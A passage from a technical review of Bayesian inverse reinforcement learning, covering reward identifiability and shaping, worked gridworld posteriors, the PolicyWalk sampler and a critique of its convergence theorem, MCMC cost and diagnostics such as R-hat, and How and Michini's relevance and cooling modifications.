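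Replacing one V with another is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a path that starts in s₀, the discounted additions cancel and leave a total of −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. A constant Φ gives the constant shift that already makes a flat prior improper. If the process can end, Φ must be zero in the terminal states, or the total would depend on when the agent stops.

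Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that the Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to shaping and, if the reward can depend on the next state, S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for different next states but keeps each action's expected reward the same, so a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability is indistinguishable from a certain reward of 0. If the observer sees only trajectories, the rewards in states that the demonstrator can never reach are also undetermined.

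For soft-optimal demonstrators, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward is (1/β) log P(a | s) plus the same terms in V, where V is again arbitrary. The two demonstrator models therefore leave the reward undetermined in the same directions, but they generally allow different sets of rewards, because the Boltzmann-rational formula subtracts the log probability of the best action in each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result to general state and action spaces, where the reward is determined up to shaping and changes on events of probability zero.

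A perfect demonstrator's choices restrict the reward only to an 80-dimensional region, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices restrict it to a flat 20-dimensional slice of that region.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depend only on the state, which removes most of the remaining freedom, because the formula for R(s,a) must now give the same value for every action in a state. We can add a function W to V only if, in each state, all actions lead to the same expected value of W at the next step. Cao and colleagues derive this condition for soft-optimal demonstrators, and their argument carries over because A* is the same for every reward that fits. In a process that never ends, constant functions always satisfy the condition. If no other functions do, unlimited data determine the reward up to an additive constant.

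In the two-room world, this leaves only the room reward and its constant shifts. Cao and colleagues give a test for deterministic transitions. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can move to either one in a single step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

A crossroads fails the test if the demonstrator goes left or right from it and then always comes back, because left and right are linked to each other but not to the crossroads. With γ = 0.9, we can add 0.9 to the reward of the crossroads and subtract 1 from the rewards of left and right without changing the relative value of any choice, because the demonstrator always visits one of the two immediately after the crossroads.

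Restricting rewards to states is an assumption about the demonstrator, and it may be wrong even if the resulting model fits the data. If the demonstrator in the two-room world has the button reward, an observer who allows only state rewards will still fit its behaviour perfectly and conclude with near certainty that room B is worth 1.11 more than room A.

### When the environment changes

If the learner only has to act in the environment where it watched the demonstrator, the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because all the rewards that fit have the same optimal policies. But if someone swaps the two buttons in room A, so that "stay" leads to B, a learner with the button reward keeps pressing "move" and never leaves A. A learner with the room reward or the Gaussian compromise presses "stay" and goes to B.

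Rewards that depend on the next state transfer even less reliably. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities have changed, we can pick any expected reward for that action in the new environment and find a reward function that produces it while fitting the old behaviour perfectly.

Watching the demonstrator in more than one environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that its behavior in two environments with different discount factors or transitions determines the reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough in a sense the paper defines. The two versions of the two-room world meet this condition. The demonstrator's choices in B, where nothing has changed, force any shift in V to be the same in both versions, and its choices in A then force the shift to be the same for both rooms.

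A deadline can also be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Kim and colleagues (2021) showed this for deterministic environments with a soft-optimal demonstrator, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. Suppose the demonstrator starts in room A, makes two choices and then stops, and we watch it do this many times. Its last choice affects only its immediate reward, so we can infer the difference in reward between the buttons in whichever room it is in. We can then infer from its first choice how much better it is to face the last choice in B than in A. Together these determine all four rewards up to a constant. The likelihood must depend on the time left, so this approach drops Ramachandran and Amir's assumption of a stationary policy.

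### The prior along the free directions

Without any of this extra evidence, the likelihood is constant along the free directions. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows onto the flat set of rewards that fit, but its density within that set remains proportional to the prior. With independent standard normal priors on the four rewards in the two-room world, unlimited data reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.50 for the reward for staying in B, but only to 0.87 for the reward for moving from A. The total variance falls from 4 to 2 because two of the four dimensions remain free.

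Non-Bayesian methods have to choose one reward from the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses one by least squares and gives guarantees on how accurately a finite sample recovers it. Such guarantees apply to the chosen reward, which may be far from the demonstrator's actual reward.

### The posterior in a 3 × 3 gridworld

Bajgar and colleagues computed the full posterior for a small example in their 2024 paper. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid. The top right corner has a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the cell between these two corners is unsafe, with a reward of −30. Rewards depend only on the cell, and each cell's reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The data are 50 demonstration steps. They drew the samples with ValueWalk, an MCMC method that works with action values. The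 distribution of PolicyWalk's samples did not differ detectably from ValueWalk's for any cell.

The posterior for the terminal cell includes both positive and mildly negative rewards. The demonstrator may be heading there because the cell's reward is positive, or because ending the episode avoids negative rewards in other cells. In the joint posterior, the terminal reward is negative only when the rewards of other cells are also negative.

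Shaping explains the pattern. If Φ is constant across all cells and zero after the episode ends, shaping changes the terminal reward by c and every other reward by (1 − γ)c, without changing the demonstrator's behaviour. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the seven ordinary cells have a reward of 0, then c = −12 gives rewards of −2 for the terminal cell, −1.2 for the ordinary cells and −31.2 for the unsafe one. If moves into a wall leave the agent where it is, this is the only way to change the rewards without affecting behaviour, so even with unlimited data the terminal reward would have a normal posterior with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 9.6. The posterior probability of a negative terminal reward would be 36%, although the true value is 10.

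The posterior for the unsafe cell is strongly skewed. The demonstrator never enters it, so the data can only show that its reward is low enough to avoid. Suppose again that γ = 0.9, and also that moves never fail and the observer knows the other eight rewards. The direct route takes two moves and the detour takes four, so the detour is better if

0.9u + 8.1 < 6.56,

where u is the reward of the unsafe cell. This means that u is below about −1.7. With β = 3, their default value, a demonstrator facing rewards this large rarely errs, so the likelihood is nearly flat below the threshold and close to zero above it. The posterior is then approximately the prior with everything above −1.7 removed. Its mean is −9.1, and it gives only a 0.3% probability to values below the true reward of −30. Bajgar and colleagues report that the posterior tends to concentrate around the true rewards, but for a cell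 that the demonstrator always avoids, the lower end of the range comes from the prior.

The joint posterior also has sharp edges, where the ratio of two rewards almost never crosses a threshold, and some correlations between cells are very strong. Nearly all the probability is on rewards that make the unsafe cell worse than the two cells below it. Independent normal distributions could not represent this shape. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in the action values, which the Bellman equation links from one state to the next.

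Correlations like these slow down a sampler that changes one reward at a time. If the terminal reward is 10 and the ordinary cells have reward 0, lowering only the terminal reward to −2 makes the recorded choices look like mistakes, because the demonstrator could have earned 0 by wandering forever. The sampler has to lower the ordinary rewards as well, through many small moves that each keep the recorded choices plausible.

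## PolicyWalk: the original sampler and its convergence theorem

Ramachandran and Amir built PolicyWalk to sample from the reward posterior. It changes one reward at a time, so it is vulnerable to the correlations just described. It saves computation mainly by storing the optimal policy for its current rewards and recomputing that policy only when a move makes it out of date. The 2007 paper also offers a proof that the walk converges quickly.

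### The algorithm

PolicyWalk modifies an older method called GridWalk, for which Ramachandran and Amir cite Vempala's survey *Geometric Random Walks* (2005). GridWalk moves over a grid of points whose coordinates are integer multiples of a spacing δ. Two points are neighbours if they differ by δ in exactly one coordinate, so with N unknown rewards each point has 2N neighbours. At each step the walk picks a neighbour at random and moves there, unless that neighbour lies outside the permitted region. To sample from a non-uniform density, we add the Metropolis rule.

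Ramachandran and Amir's version runs as follows.

1. Pick a starting reward vector R on the grid.
2. Find an optimal policy π for R by policy iteration.
3. Repeat:
   - (a) Propose a move to R̃, one of the 2N neighbours of R, each with equal probability.
   - (b) Compute Q^π(s,a) under R̃ for every state and action. This is the value of taking a in s and then following π.
   - (c) Check whether any action in any state now has a higher value than π's own action there. If one does, run policy iteration on R̃, starting from π, to get a new policy π̃. Move to R̃ and π̃ together with probability min{1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)}. If no action does better, move to R̃ with the same probability and keep π.
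4. Return R.

Policy iteration computes the value of every state under the current policy by solving N linear equations, then changes the policy to take the highest-value action in each state. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. Starting from the old policy helps because a small change to one reward usually alters the best action in few states, if any.

The test in line (c) is the optimality condition behind Ng and Russell's inequalities. If π passes, Q^π equals Q* and the likelihood is exact; otherwise, the proposed reward lies outside the region where π is optimal. Line (b) takes little computation because values are linear in the rewards for a fixed policy. Raising one state's reward by δ raises each state's value by δ times the expected discounted number of visits from that state to the changed one, and these visit counts stay the same until the policy changes.

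Line 4 returns a single reward vector, and line 3 has no stopping rule. To estimate the posterior mean, the quantity Ramachandran and Amir wanted, an analyst averages many reward vectors from the walk, usually after discarding the early ones.

Lines (b) and (c) do not require the proposal to be a neighbour on a grid. Frieze and Kannan already thought in 1999, in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, that the ball walk, which steps to a random point within a fixed distance, was in some sense preferable because better bounds on its convergence time were known. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the density to propose distant points. Its runs took 100 warm-up steps and then 200 samples, generally thinned to 50.

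### Three steps in the two-room world

Suppose each room in the two-room world has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, which the demonstrator collects at every step it spends there. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 2, and let δ = 0.5, so the grid has 25 points. The record contains one "move" in room A and two "stay" choices in room B.

The walk starts at rewards of 0 for A and 0.5 for B. The optimal policy is to move in A and stay in B. Staying in B forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and starting in A is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. In both rooms the recorded action is worth 0.45 more than the alternative, so each recorded choice has probability 0.711 and the three together have likelihood 0.359. The prior is uniform, so the acceptance ratio is a ratio of likelihoods. In the three steps shown in the table, a random number between 0 and 1 decides each uncertain acceptance.

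| Step | Rewards of A and B | Proposal | Old policy still optimal? | Likelihood at proposal | Ratio | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes, tied | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.21 | Accept |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | No | 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.64 | Reject |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | Yes | 0.359 | 2.87 | Not needed | Accept |

Only step 2 needs policy iteration. Under the old policy and the proposed rewards, B has value 0 and A has value 0.5. Staying in A once would give 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, more than the 0.5 from moving, so the old policy is not optimal for these rewards. Policy iteration switches both rooms at once, to "stay" in A and "move" in B, and a second round changes nothing. Under the new policy A has value 5 and B has value 4.5, and all the demonstrator's recorded choices are suboptimal under the proposed rewards. The walk rejects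 the proposal, discards the new policy and counts (0.5, 0.5) a second time.

After step 3 the walk is at (0.5, 1), which is the starting point with 0.5 added to both rewards. The two points predict the same behaviour and have the same posterior density, but the walk cannot move between them in a single step.

Over a long run, the walk spends 89% of its time at points where B has the higher reward, 2% where A does, and 9% at ties. The ties come from the coarse grid, since a continuous posterior would give them zero probability.

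Frieze and Kannan suggest a spacing of order 1/L, where L is the largest rate at which the log-density changes over the region, measured against the largest change in any coordinate. For k recorded choices and the softmax likelihood, L is at most 2βk/(1 − γ), because changing every reward by at most d changes every Q* by at most d/(1 − γ). In this example the bound is 120, which gives a spacing of about 0.008. The exact L within the reward bounds is only about 10.5, so a spacing of about 0.1 would do.

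### Why the walk visits points in the right proportions

Take two neighbouring reward vectors R and R̃. In the long run, the rate of moves from R to R̃ is the share of time spent at R, times the chance 1/(2N) of proposing R̃, times the chance of accepting. If the shares of time are proportional to the posterior density, this product is proportional to

(1/(2N)) × min{P(R | D), P(R̃ | D)},

which is the same with R and R̃ exchanged. The moves between every pair of neighbours then balance, and the distribution stays as it is. Frieze and Kannan give the same property for the grid walk with the Metropolis rule. The policy that PolicyWalk carries along does not disturb it. When two policies tie, the walk may hold either, but Q* is the same for both and so is the density.

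PolicyWalk picks neighbours from the whole grid, including points outside the bounds on the rewards, where the prior is zero and the walk always rejects. A program that proposed only neighbours inside the bounds would need a correction. Without one, it would visit a corner of the cube half as often as an interior point under a flat density, because a corner has N neighbours and an interior point has 2N. Every accepted move changes the sum of the coordinates by one grid step, so a walk that never stayed put would alternate between even and odd points forever and never converge. Rejections break the alternation. To avoid such cases, Vempala considers only lazy walks, which stay put at each step with probability one half.

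Balance does not determine how long the run must be. Vempala explains slow convergence by bottlenecks. If the space can be divided into two parts so that the walk rarely crosses between them, relative to the time it spends in the smaller part, the walk takes a long time to visit each part in proportion to its probability. The conductance φ is the smallest ratio of crossings to time spent in the smaller part, over all divisions. Crossing the worst bottleneck takes about 1/φ steps, and halving the walk's distance from the target takes at most on the order of 1/φ² steps.

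### Theorem 4 and its proof

Ramachandran and Amir call a chain "rapidly mixing" if the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially. Their Theorem 4 states that under a uniform prior on the cube −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax, if Rmax is of order 1/N, PolicyWalk samples the posterior to within an error ε in

O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

The proof rests on a result that Applegate and Kannan (1991) developed to compute volumes and integrals, in *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions*. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, as with a normal distribution, so it has no valleys. *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm* recounts that they showed a random walk with the Metropolis rule samples log-concave densities quickly, by extending an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how narrow a bottleneck can be.

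Ramachandran and Amir use a version that tolerates some departure from log-concavity. Let f be the logarithm of the density on a cube of half-width Rmax. The version needs two numbers. One is the rate of change L defined above. The other, which I will not call β because that letter has a use already, is η, the most by which f can dip below a straight line between two of its points:

f(λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂) ≥ λf(R₁) + (1 − λ)f(R₂) − η.

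The walk then mixes in O(N² Rmax² L² e^(2η) log(1/ε)) steps.

Part of this formula is easy to explain. On a grid with spacing 1/L, crossing a reward's range takes about 2Rmax L steps, and a random walk needs roughly the square of that number of moves. Only one proposal in N is for a given reward, which contributes one factor of N. We would expect the factor e^(2η) from Vempala's account, because a valley that cuts the flow between two regions by a factor of e^η can raise 1/φ² by a factor of e^(2η).

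To apply the result, the proof of Theorem 4 must bound L and η. It takes f(R) = β Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i), the logarithm of the unnormalised likelihood. Since Q* is convex in the rewards, f is convex too, which is the opposite of what the theorem would like. The proof gets round this by comparing f with a linear function. Fix any policy π and let f_π be the same sum with Q^π in place of Q*. Every action value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so with N terms in the sum f_π is never more than 2βN Rmax/(1 − γ) below f, and never above it. At any mixture of two reward vectors, f is at least f_π, f_π is exactly the mixture of its values at the ends, and these are at most 2βN Rmax/(1 − γ) below the values of f. Hence

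η ≤ 2βN Rmax/(1 − γ),

which stays bounded as N grows if Rmax is of order 1/N.

The printed derivation of the bound on L has a gap, because it divides the largest possible change in f by a distance of order 1/N, which assumes that no two reward vectors are closer than that. The conclusion is still right, because Q* changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any reward, so L is at most βN/(1 − γ). Substituting both bounds gives N² × (1/N²) × N² × a constant, which is the N² in the theorem.

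### Two repairs: the softmax sum and the length of the record

The proof of Theorem 4 leaves out the softmax sum, so it applies to the wrong density. The result still holds when the sum is included, as shown below.

With |A| actions, the log-probability of a recorded choice is

log P(a | s, R) = −log Σ_b exp(β[Q*(s,b) − Q*(s,a)]).

No difference inside the brackets exceeds 2Rmax/(1 − γ) in size, so the log-probability always lies within 2βRmax/(1 − γ) of −log |A|, the value for a demonstrator who chooses at random. The log-likelihood of k choices therefore stays within 2βkRmax/(1 − γ) of −k log |A| everywhere in the cube. It can never dip below a line between two of its points by more than the width of that band, so

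η ≤ 4βkRmax/(1 − γ), and L ≤ 2βk/(1 − γ).

Both are twice the bounds for the unnormalised density, and the order of the result is unchanged.

These bounds use k where the proof has N, because the sum in f runs over recorded choices and the proof uses N for both the number of choices and the number of states. Theorem 4 therefore assumes about one recorded choice per state. The argument requires kRmax to stay bounded. If the record has a fixed length, Rmax need not shrink as the number of states grows. But if the number of choices grows like N² and Rmax = 1/N, the bound on η grows in proportion to N and the guaranteed number of steps becomes exponential in N.

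The constant is also very large. With β = 1, γ = 0.9, one choice per state and Rmax = 1/N, the paper's own bound gives η = 20 and a factor e^(2η) of about 2 × 10¹⁷ for any N. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead criticises Theorem 4 because the bound does not apply to infinite state spaces, and for finite approximations to them the N² growth leaves it "rapidly becoming vacuous". For example, dividing each of four continuous variables into 100 values gives 10⁸ states and N² = 10¹⁶. The objection is fair, but the exponential factor already makes the guarantee useless in practice at much smaller N.

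The theorem also bounds only the number of steps, not the work in each. A step that refreshes all N|A| action values takes at least N|A| operations, which brings the total to N³|A| or more, not counting policy iteration.

### Fast mixing where the data say little

The method used to bound η also limits how much the demonstrations can change the prior odds. Let K be the ratio of the highest likelihood in the cube to the lowest. A log-likelihood cannot fall below a line between two of its points by more than its total range, so η ≤ ln K and the factor e^(2η) is at most K². Theorem 4 requires this factor to stay bounded, and its method of proof ensures this by bounding K. The posterior odds between any two reward functions then differ from the prior odds by at most a factor of K.

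The exponential factor is at most 100, for instance, only if the demonstrations favour no reward function over another by more than ten to one. In stop-or-go with β = 2 and x between −1 and 1, two "go" choices already favour x = 1 over x = −1 by 55 to 1. So the theorem guarantees fast sampling only when the posterior is still close to the prior, which we can sample directly.

This is a weakness of the proof and not necessarily of the sampler. The range of the log-likelihood is a crude bound on η, which can be zero even when the range is large. In the two-room world, for example, the value of B minus the value of A always equals the difference between their rewards, whichever room is better. The log-likelihood is therefore concave and η is zero, so the Applegate–Kannan result gives a bound of O(N² Rmax² L² log(1/ε)) steps for any Rmax and any number of choices. For exactly log-concave densities,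 Frieze and Kannan's later bound has the same leading term when the spacing is 1/L. The argument extends to Gaussian or Laplacian priors truncated to a cube, because adding a concave log-prior does not increase η. It does not extend to Beta priors with infinite density at the edges, because L is then infinite.

In other problems the exponential factor reflects a real difficulty. Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly turns down a sure reward of 0.5 to open a door that lets it choose between two prizes, but repeatedly takes the same reward over a lottery that awards one of those prizes at random. The observer never sees which prize the demonstrator chooses. The choices suggest that one prize is worth more than 0.5 and that the two average less than 0.5. With β = 2 and a uniform prior between −1 and 1 for each prize, the likelihood has equal peaks at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

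On the grid, every path from one peak to the other passes through a point where the prizes have equal value. At that point the probabilities of opening the door and refusing the lottery sum to 1, so their product is at most 0.25, compared with 0.53 at the peaks. The density on the crossing line is therefore at most 0.05% of its peak after ten choices of each kind, and about one ten-billionth of its peak after thirty of each. PolicyWalk would then stay on one side in any run of practical length, and an analyst would probably conclude that either the first or the second prize is the good one, depending on where the walk started.

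### Does rescaling remove the restriction?

Ramachandran and Amir write that requiring Rmax to be of order 1/N is "not really a restriction", because we can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing the mean without changing the optimal policy. Rescaling any single reward function does leave its optimal policy unchanged, but shrinking the cube changes the posterior whose mean the sampler computes.

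The likelihood depends on β and the scale of the rewards only through their product, so shrinking the cube by a factor of 100 without changing β gives the same posterior, after rescaling, as keeping the original cube and dividing β by 100. To keep the original posterior, we must also multiply β by 100, which leaves βRmax and the bound on η unchanged.

The optimal policy can change as well. Suppose a problem with 100 states contains two separate stop-or-go tasks with unknown rewards x and y, each between −1 and 1, and β = 2. The demonstrator goes in 30 of 40 choices on the x task and 12 of 12 on the y task. The learner must later choose between x and y.

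| | Posterior mean of x | Posterior mean of y | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bounds, β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.81 | y |
| Bounds of ±0.01, mean multiplied by 100 | 0.07 | 0.04 | x |

With the original bounds, the ten "stop" choices show that x is only moderately attractive, while the absence of any "stop" for y points to a larger reward. In the shrunken problem, the model predicts nearly random behaviour, so each "stop" cancels one "go". This leaves a surplus of 20 "go" choices for x and 12 for y, so x ranks above y.

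### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir's evidence that PolicyWalk works in practice comes from simulations. They generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew each state's reward independently from a Gaussian distribution. One demonstrator was an incompletely trained learner that used Q-learning, which improves estimates of the action values by trial and error. The other was a slightly short-sighted planner. Both depart mildly from the softmax model.

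They ran PolicyWalk with a uniform prior on the resulting trajectories and compared it with Ng and Russell's algorithm on two measures: the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true reward vectors, and the value that the learned policy loses under the true reward, summed over states. PolicyWalk did better on both, but the paper shows the results only as plots against the number of states and doesn't report β, δ, Rmax, the length of the trajectories or the number of sampling steps. N² is a million for the largest problems, and without the number of steps a reader can't judge whether the walk had come near its target distribution on them. The paper also refers to equation (3) when describing the runs, so it is unclear whether the program included the softmax sum.

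The comparison of reward distances is hard to interpret for another reason. Behaviour determines the reward at best up to its scale and a constant shift, and a linear programme tends to return rewards at the edge of the permitted range. Suppose the true rewards have standard deviation σ and Rmax = 3σ. A method that got every sign right but set each reward to ±Rmax would have a typical error of 2.3σ per state, while an estimate of zero everywhere would have an error of σ. A posterior mean stays near the middle of the range when the evidence is weak, so it has an advantage that has little to do with how much the method learned. The paper does not mention putting the estimates on a common scale. The policy loss is stronger evidence because the scale of an estimated reward does not affect its optimal policy.

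Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior itself on an MDP with 16 states. They generated reward functions, kept those that led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and treated the remaining ones as the true distribution. This is a sound check because it needs no Markov chain and tests the softmax assumption along with the sampler. It is practical only for small problems, since even 16 states with two actions each allow 65,536 deterministic policies, and few random reward functions will reproduce a trajectory that covers most of the states. Ramachandran and Amir compared the distributions using scatter plots for two arbitrarily chosen states and judged them to be very close. However, the rewards of two states can match even if the correlations among the other 14 are wrong, and they gave no numerical measure of the difference with the plots.

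Their remaining experiment, on the adventure games, compared priors, not samplers. Later uses of the method have supported the concern about size more than the one about correctness. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) accept that MCMC can sample the true reward posterior but object that it scales poorly to higher dimensions.

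## The cost of solving a decision problem at every step

PolicyWalk is slower on larger problems because each step takes more arithmetic and the walk must run for more steps before its samples approximate the posterior.

### What one step costs

An MDP with 400 states and 9 actions can represent a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent moves in one of eight directions or stays put. In each round of policy iteration, solving the linear equations for the state values takes about (2/3)N³ arithmetic operations, or 43 million. Computing the values of all 3,600 state-action pairs, each with a sum over 400 possible next states, takes about 2N²|A| more, or 2.9 million. A proposal that changes the optimal policy needs at least two rounds, one to find the new policy and one to confirm that no further change helps. Two rounds take about 91 million operations, or 9 milliseconds on a computer that performs 10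 billion a second. With 4,000 states, they take 86 billion operations, or 8.6 seconds.

Sparse environments need less computation. If each action in the small grid can lead to only three cells, one round of value iteration takes about 22,000 operations. At γ = 0.99, reducing the error to one per cent of its starting size takes 459 rounds, or about 10 million operations. This is about a ninth of the number that policy iteration needs with dense matrices.

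Real programs are often much slower than this arithmetic suggests. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, timed Bayesian IRL on a 400-state grid with γ = 0.99, using Matlab code not optimised for speed. Each step took 3.27 seconds, and the run of 105 steps took 344 seconds.

### Why the walk needs more steps

Successive samples resemble each other, so a long run contains much less information than its length suggests. The effective sample size measures how much. For n samples it is

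n / (1 + 2 Σ_t ρ_t),

where ρ_t is the correlation between samples t steps apart. The standard error of an estimated posterior mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of this number, so 400 effective samples give an error of 5% of a standard deviation.

The size of the moves has a large effect. The table is for a Metropolis walk on a single reward, with a normal posterior of standard deviation 1 and normally distributed proposed changes.

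| Standard deviation of the proposed change | Share of proposals accepted | Steps per effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 430 |
| 2.4 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 60 |

With small moves, the walk accepts nearly every proposal but takes hundreds of steps to cross the distribution. With very large moves, it repeats the same value dozens of times between acceptances. The best move size is a little over twice the posterior's width, but the analyst doesn't know that width in advance, and it differs from one reward to another.

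If a walk over 400 independent rewards changes one at random per step, it proposes a change to each reward only once every 400 steps on average. It needs about 2,150 steps per effective sample with the best move size and about 170,000 with moves of 0.1. Changing all the rewards together also takes many steps, because the small losses in density multiply and the walk has to use moves of about 0.12 in each reward. It then accepts 23% of proposals and needs about 1,200 steps per effective sample. Either way, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of rewards.

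With 400 states, the one-at-a-time walk needs 860,000 steps to produce 400 effective samples of each reward. If each step takes 91 million operations, the run lasts 2.2 hours. With 4,000 states, it lasts 2.3 years, because it needs ten times as many steps and each step takes roughly a thousand times as much work.

This assumes independent rewards, which the gridworld posterior showed to be unrealistic. If two rewards have a posterior correlation of 0.99, a sampler that redraws each in turn from its exact conditional distribution still needs about 100 rounds per effective sample.

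### Burn-in, effective sample size and R-hat

Analysts usually check a run in three ways. They discard an initial stretch, the burn-in, during which the walk is still travelling from its starting point towards probable rewards. They estimate the effective sample size from the remaining samples. And they run several walks from different starting points and compare them with the R-hat statistic, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992. Let W be the average variance within the walks and B the variance of their means. For long runs,

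R-hat = √((W + B)/W).

If all the chains have explored the same distribution, their means agree and R-hat is close to 1. Analysts used to accept values up to 1.1, but many now want R-hat below 1.01.

All three checks can fail when the posterior has several peaks. In the earlier example of the demonstrator who opens the door but refuses the lottery, one prize must be good and the other bad. The first prize's reward might average 0.7 around one peak and −0.7 around the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each. A walk that starts near one peak settles quickly, so its trace looks as if the burn-in is over. Its effective sample size can also be large, since the formula uses only the correlations among the values the walk has visited.

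R-hat works better if the walks split between the peaks. With two walks on each peak, it is about 4.2, which is a clear warning. But if each of four walks is equally likely to settle on either peak, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four settle on the same one, and R-hat is then close to 1. The risk is greater when one peak attracts fewer starting points than the other. If a peak attracts 10% of starting points, four walks started at random all miss it about 66% of the time.

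R-hat also depends on the quantity it is computed for. The two peaks have the same posterior density and the same sum of the prizes' rewards. An analyst who computes R-hat only for the log posterior, a common choice for monitoring a run, will therefore find it close to 1 even if the walks have split between the peaks.

An analyst can't use a high R-hat to work out how to combine the walks. If three of the four settle on one side, the pooled mean for the first prize is 0.35 instead of 0. Pooling weights each peak by the number of walks that reached it, which depends on where they started and not on how probable the peak is.

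### Reusing and caching solutions

PolicyWalk already avoids much of the work by reusing the old policy. A program can save more by storing the inverse of the matrix in the policy's linear equations. This inverse contains the expected discounted visits from each state to every other. When one reward changes, updating the values then takes only N operations, and checking for better actions takes one sweep of 2.9 million operations. If policy changes are rare, the run time falls from 2.2 hours to about 4 minutes in the earlier example, and from 2.3 years to about 3 days with 4,000 states.

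When the policy changes in only a few states, the program can also avoid a fresh N³ solve by updating the inverse. Each changed state takes about 4N² operations, or 640,000, so updating takes less computation than solving the equations again unless the policy changes in more than about 65 states. Rounding errors accumulate, so the program should occasionally recompute the inverse from scratch. Apart from rounding, the walk visits the same rewards as before and the target distribution doesn't change. Large moves reduce the saving because more proposals cross into another optimality region.

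The program could also keep the solutions for every region it has visited. Choi and Kim use a cache of this kind in their search for the MAP reward. When a proposal falls outside the current region, the program tests whether any stored policy is optimal for the proposal before solving anything. The target is again unchanged, but the method uses more memory. In the 400-state example, each inverse takes 1.3 megabytes and each test takes 3.2 million operations, so after about 28 failed tests, running policy iteration would have been quicker. A cache helps most when the walk keeps returning to a few regions, which is more likely with a few unknowns than with hundreds.

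### Sampling feature weights

The simplest way to reduce the number of steps is to reduce the number of unknowns. If five feature weights determine the rewards of all 400 states, the walk needs about 26 steps per effective sample instead of 2,150. The run then takes about a minute and a half, even with policy iteration at every step.

Each policy's values are also linear in the weights. For a fixed policy, the program can store the expected discounted total of each feature from each state, a table of 400 × 5 numbers, and multiply the table by any new weights to get the values. The sampler then targets the exact posterior under the prior on weights, so the posterior's spread doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of features.

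### Concentrating on states near the demonstrations

How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, argued that it is naive to infer rewards for the whole state space from demonstrations that cover a small part of it. Changing the reward of a state far from the demonstrations hardly changes the likelihood or the prior, so the Markov chain accepts almost every such proposal and the estimate drifts.

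The modified sampler gives each state a relevance between 0 and 1. It computes this by summing the state's similarity to every recorded state, where similarity falls with distance, and dividing by the largest such sum for any state. The sampler picks states at random, accepting each with probability equal to its relevance, until it accepts one. It then raises or lowers that state's reward as PolicyWalk does.

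They also added a cooling schedule, which raises the posterior ratio in the acceptance rule to a power that increases during the run.

Michini tested both changes on a 15 × 15 grid divided into five rooms, with 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each, and counted how many of the 5,000 recorded actions disagreed with the optimal policy for the walk's current rewards. The original method levelled off at about 500 disagreements after roughly 600 steps. Adding cooling brought it to the same level about three times faster. Adding both cooling and the relevance function made it settle about ten times faster, with about half as many disagreements. The simulated expert chose a random action 5% of the time, so even the true reward would leave about 190 disagreements.

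These speed-ups measure how quickly the walk finds a reward function that fits the demonstrations, not how quickly it samples the posterior. In 600 steps on 225 states, each state's reward receives fewer than three proposals on average, far too few to explore its range.

The relevance function alone leaves the target distribution unchanged as long as every state has some relevance, because a move and its reverse pick the same state with the same probability. But the relevance of distant states can be almost zero. With the narrower of Michini's two kernels, a state one cell away from a recorded one has e⁻⁵⁰ times its relevance, so the distant state's reward stays at its starting value, the peak of the prior, for the whole run. The sampler is effectively targeting the posterior conditional on those starting values being exactly right, and its output shows no uncertainty about the states where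 the demonstrations give the least information. The wandering that How and Michini wanted to stop was correct for those rewards, since their posterior is close to the prior.

Cooling changes the target much more. Michini's runs raised the posterior to a power that started at 25 and rose by 1 every 50 steps. At a power of 25, a move that halves the posterior density has a one in 34 million chance of being accepted, so the walk climbs almost straight to a nearby peak. The samples can give a good point estimate, but their spread no longer measures uncertainty, and their average approximates a posterior peak rather than the posterior mean.

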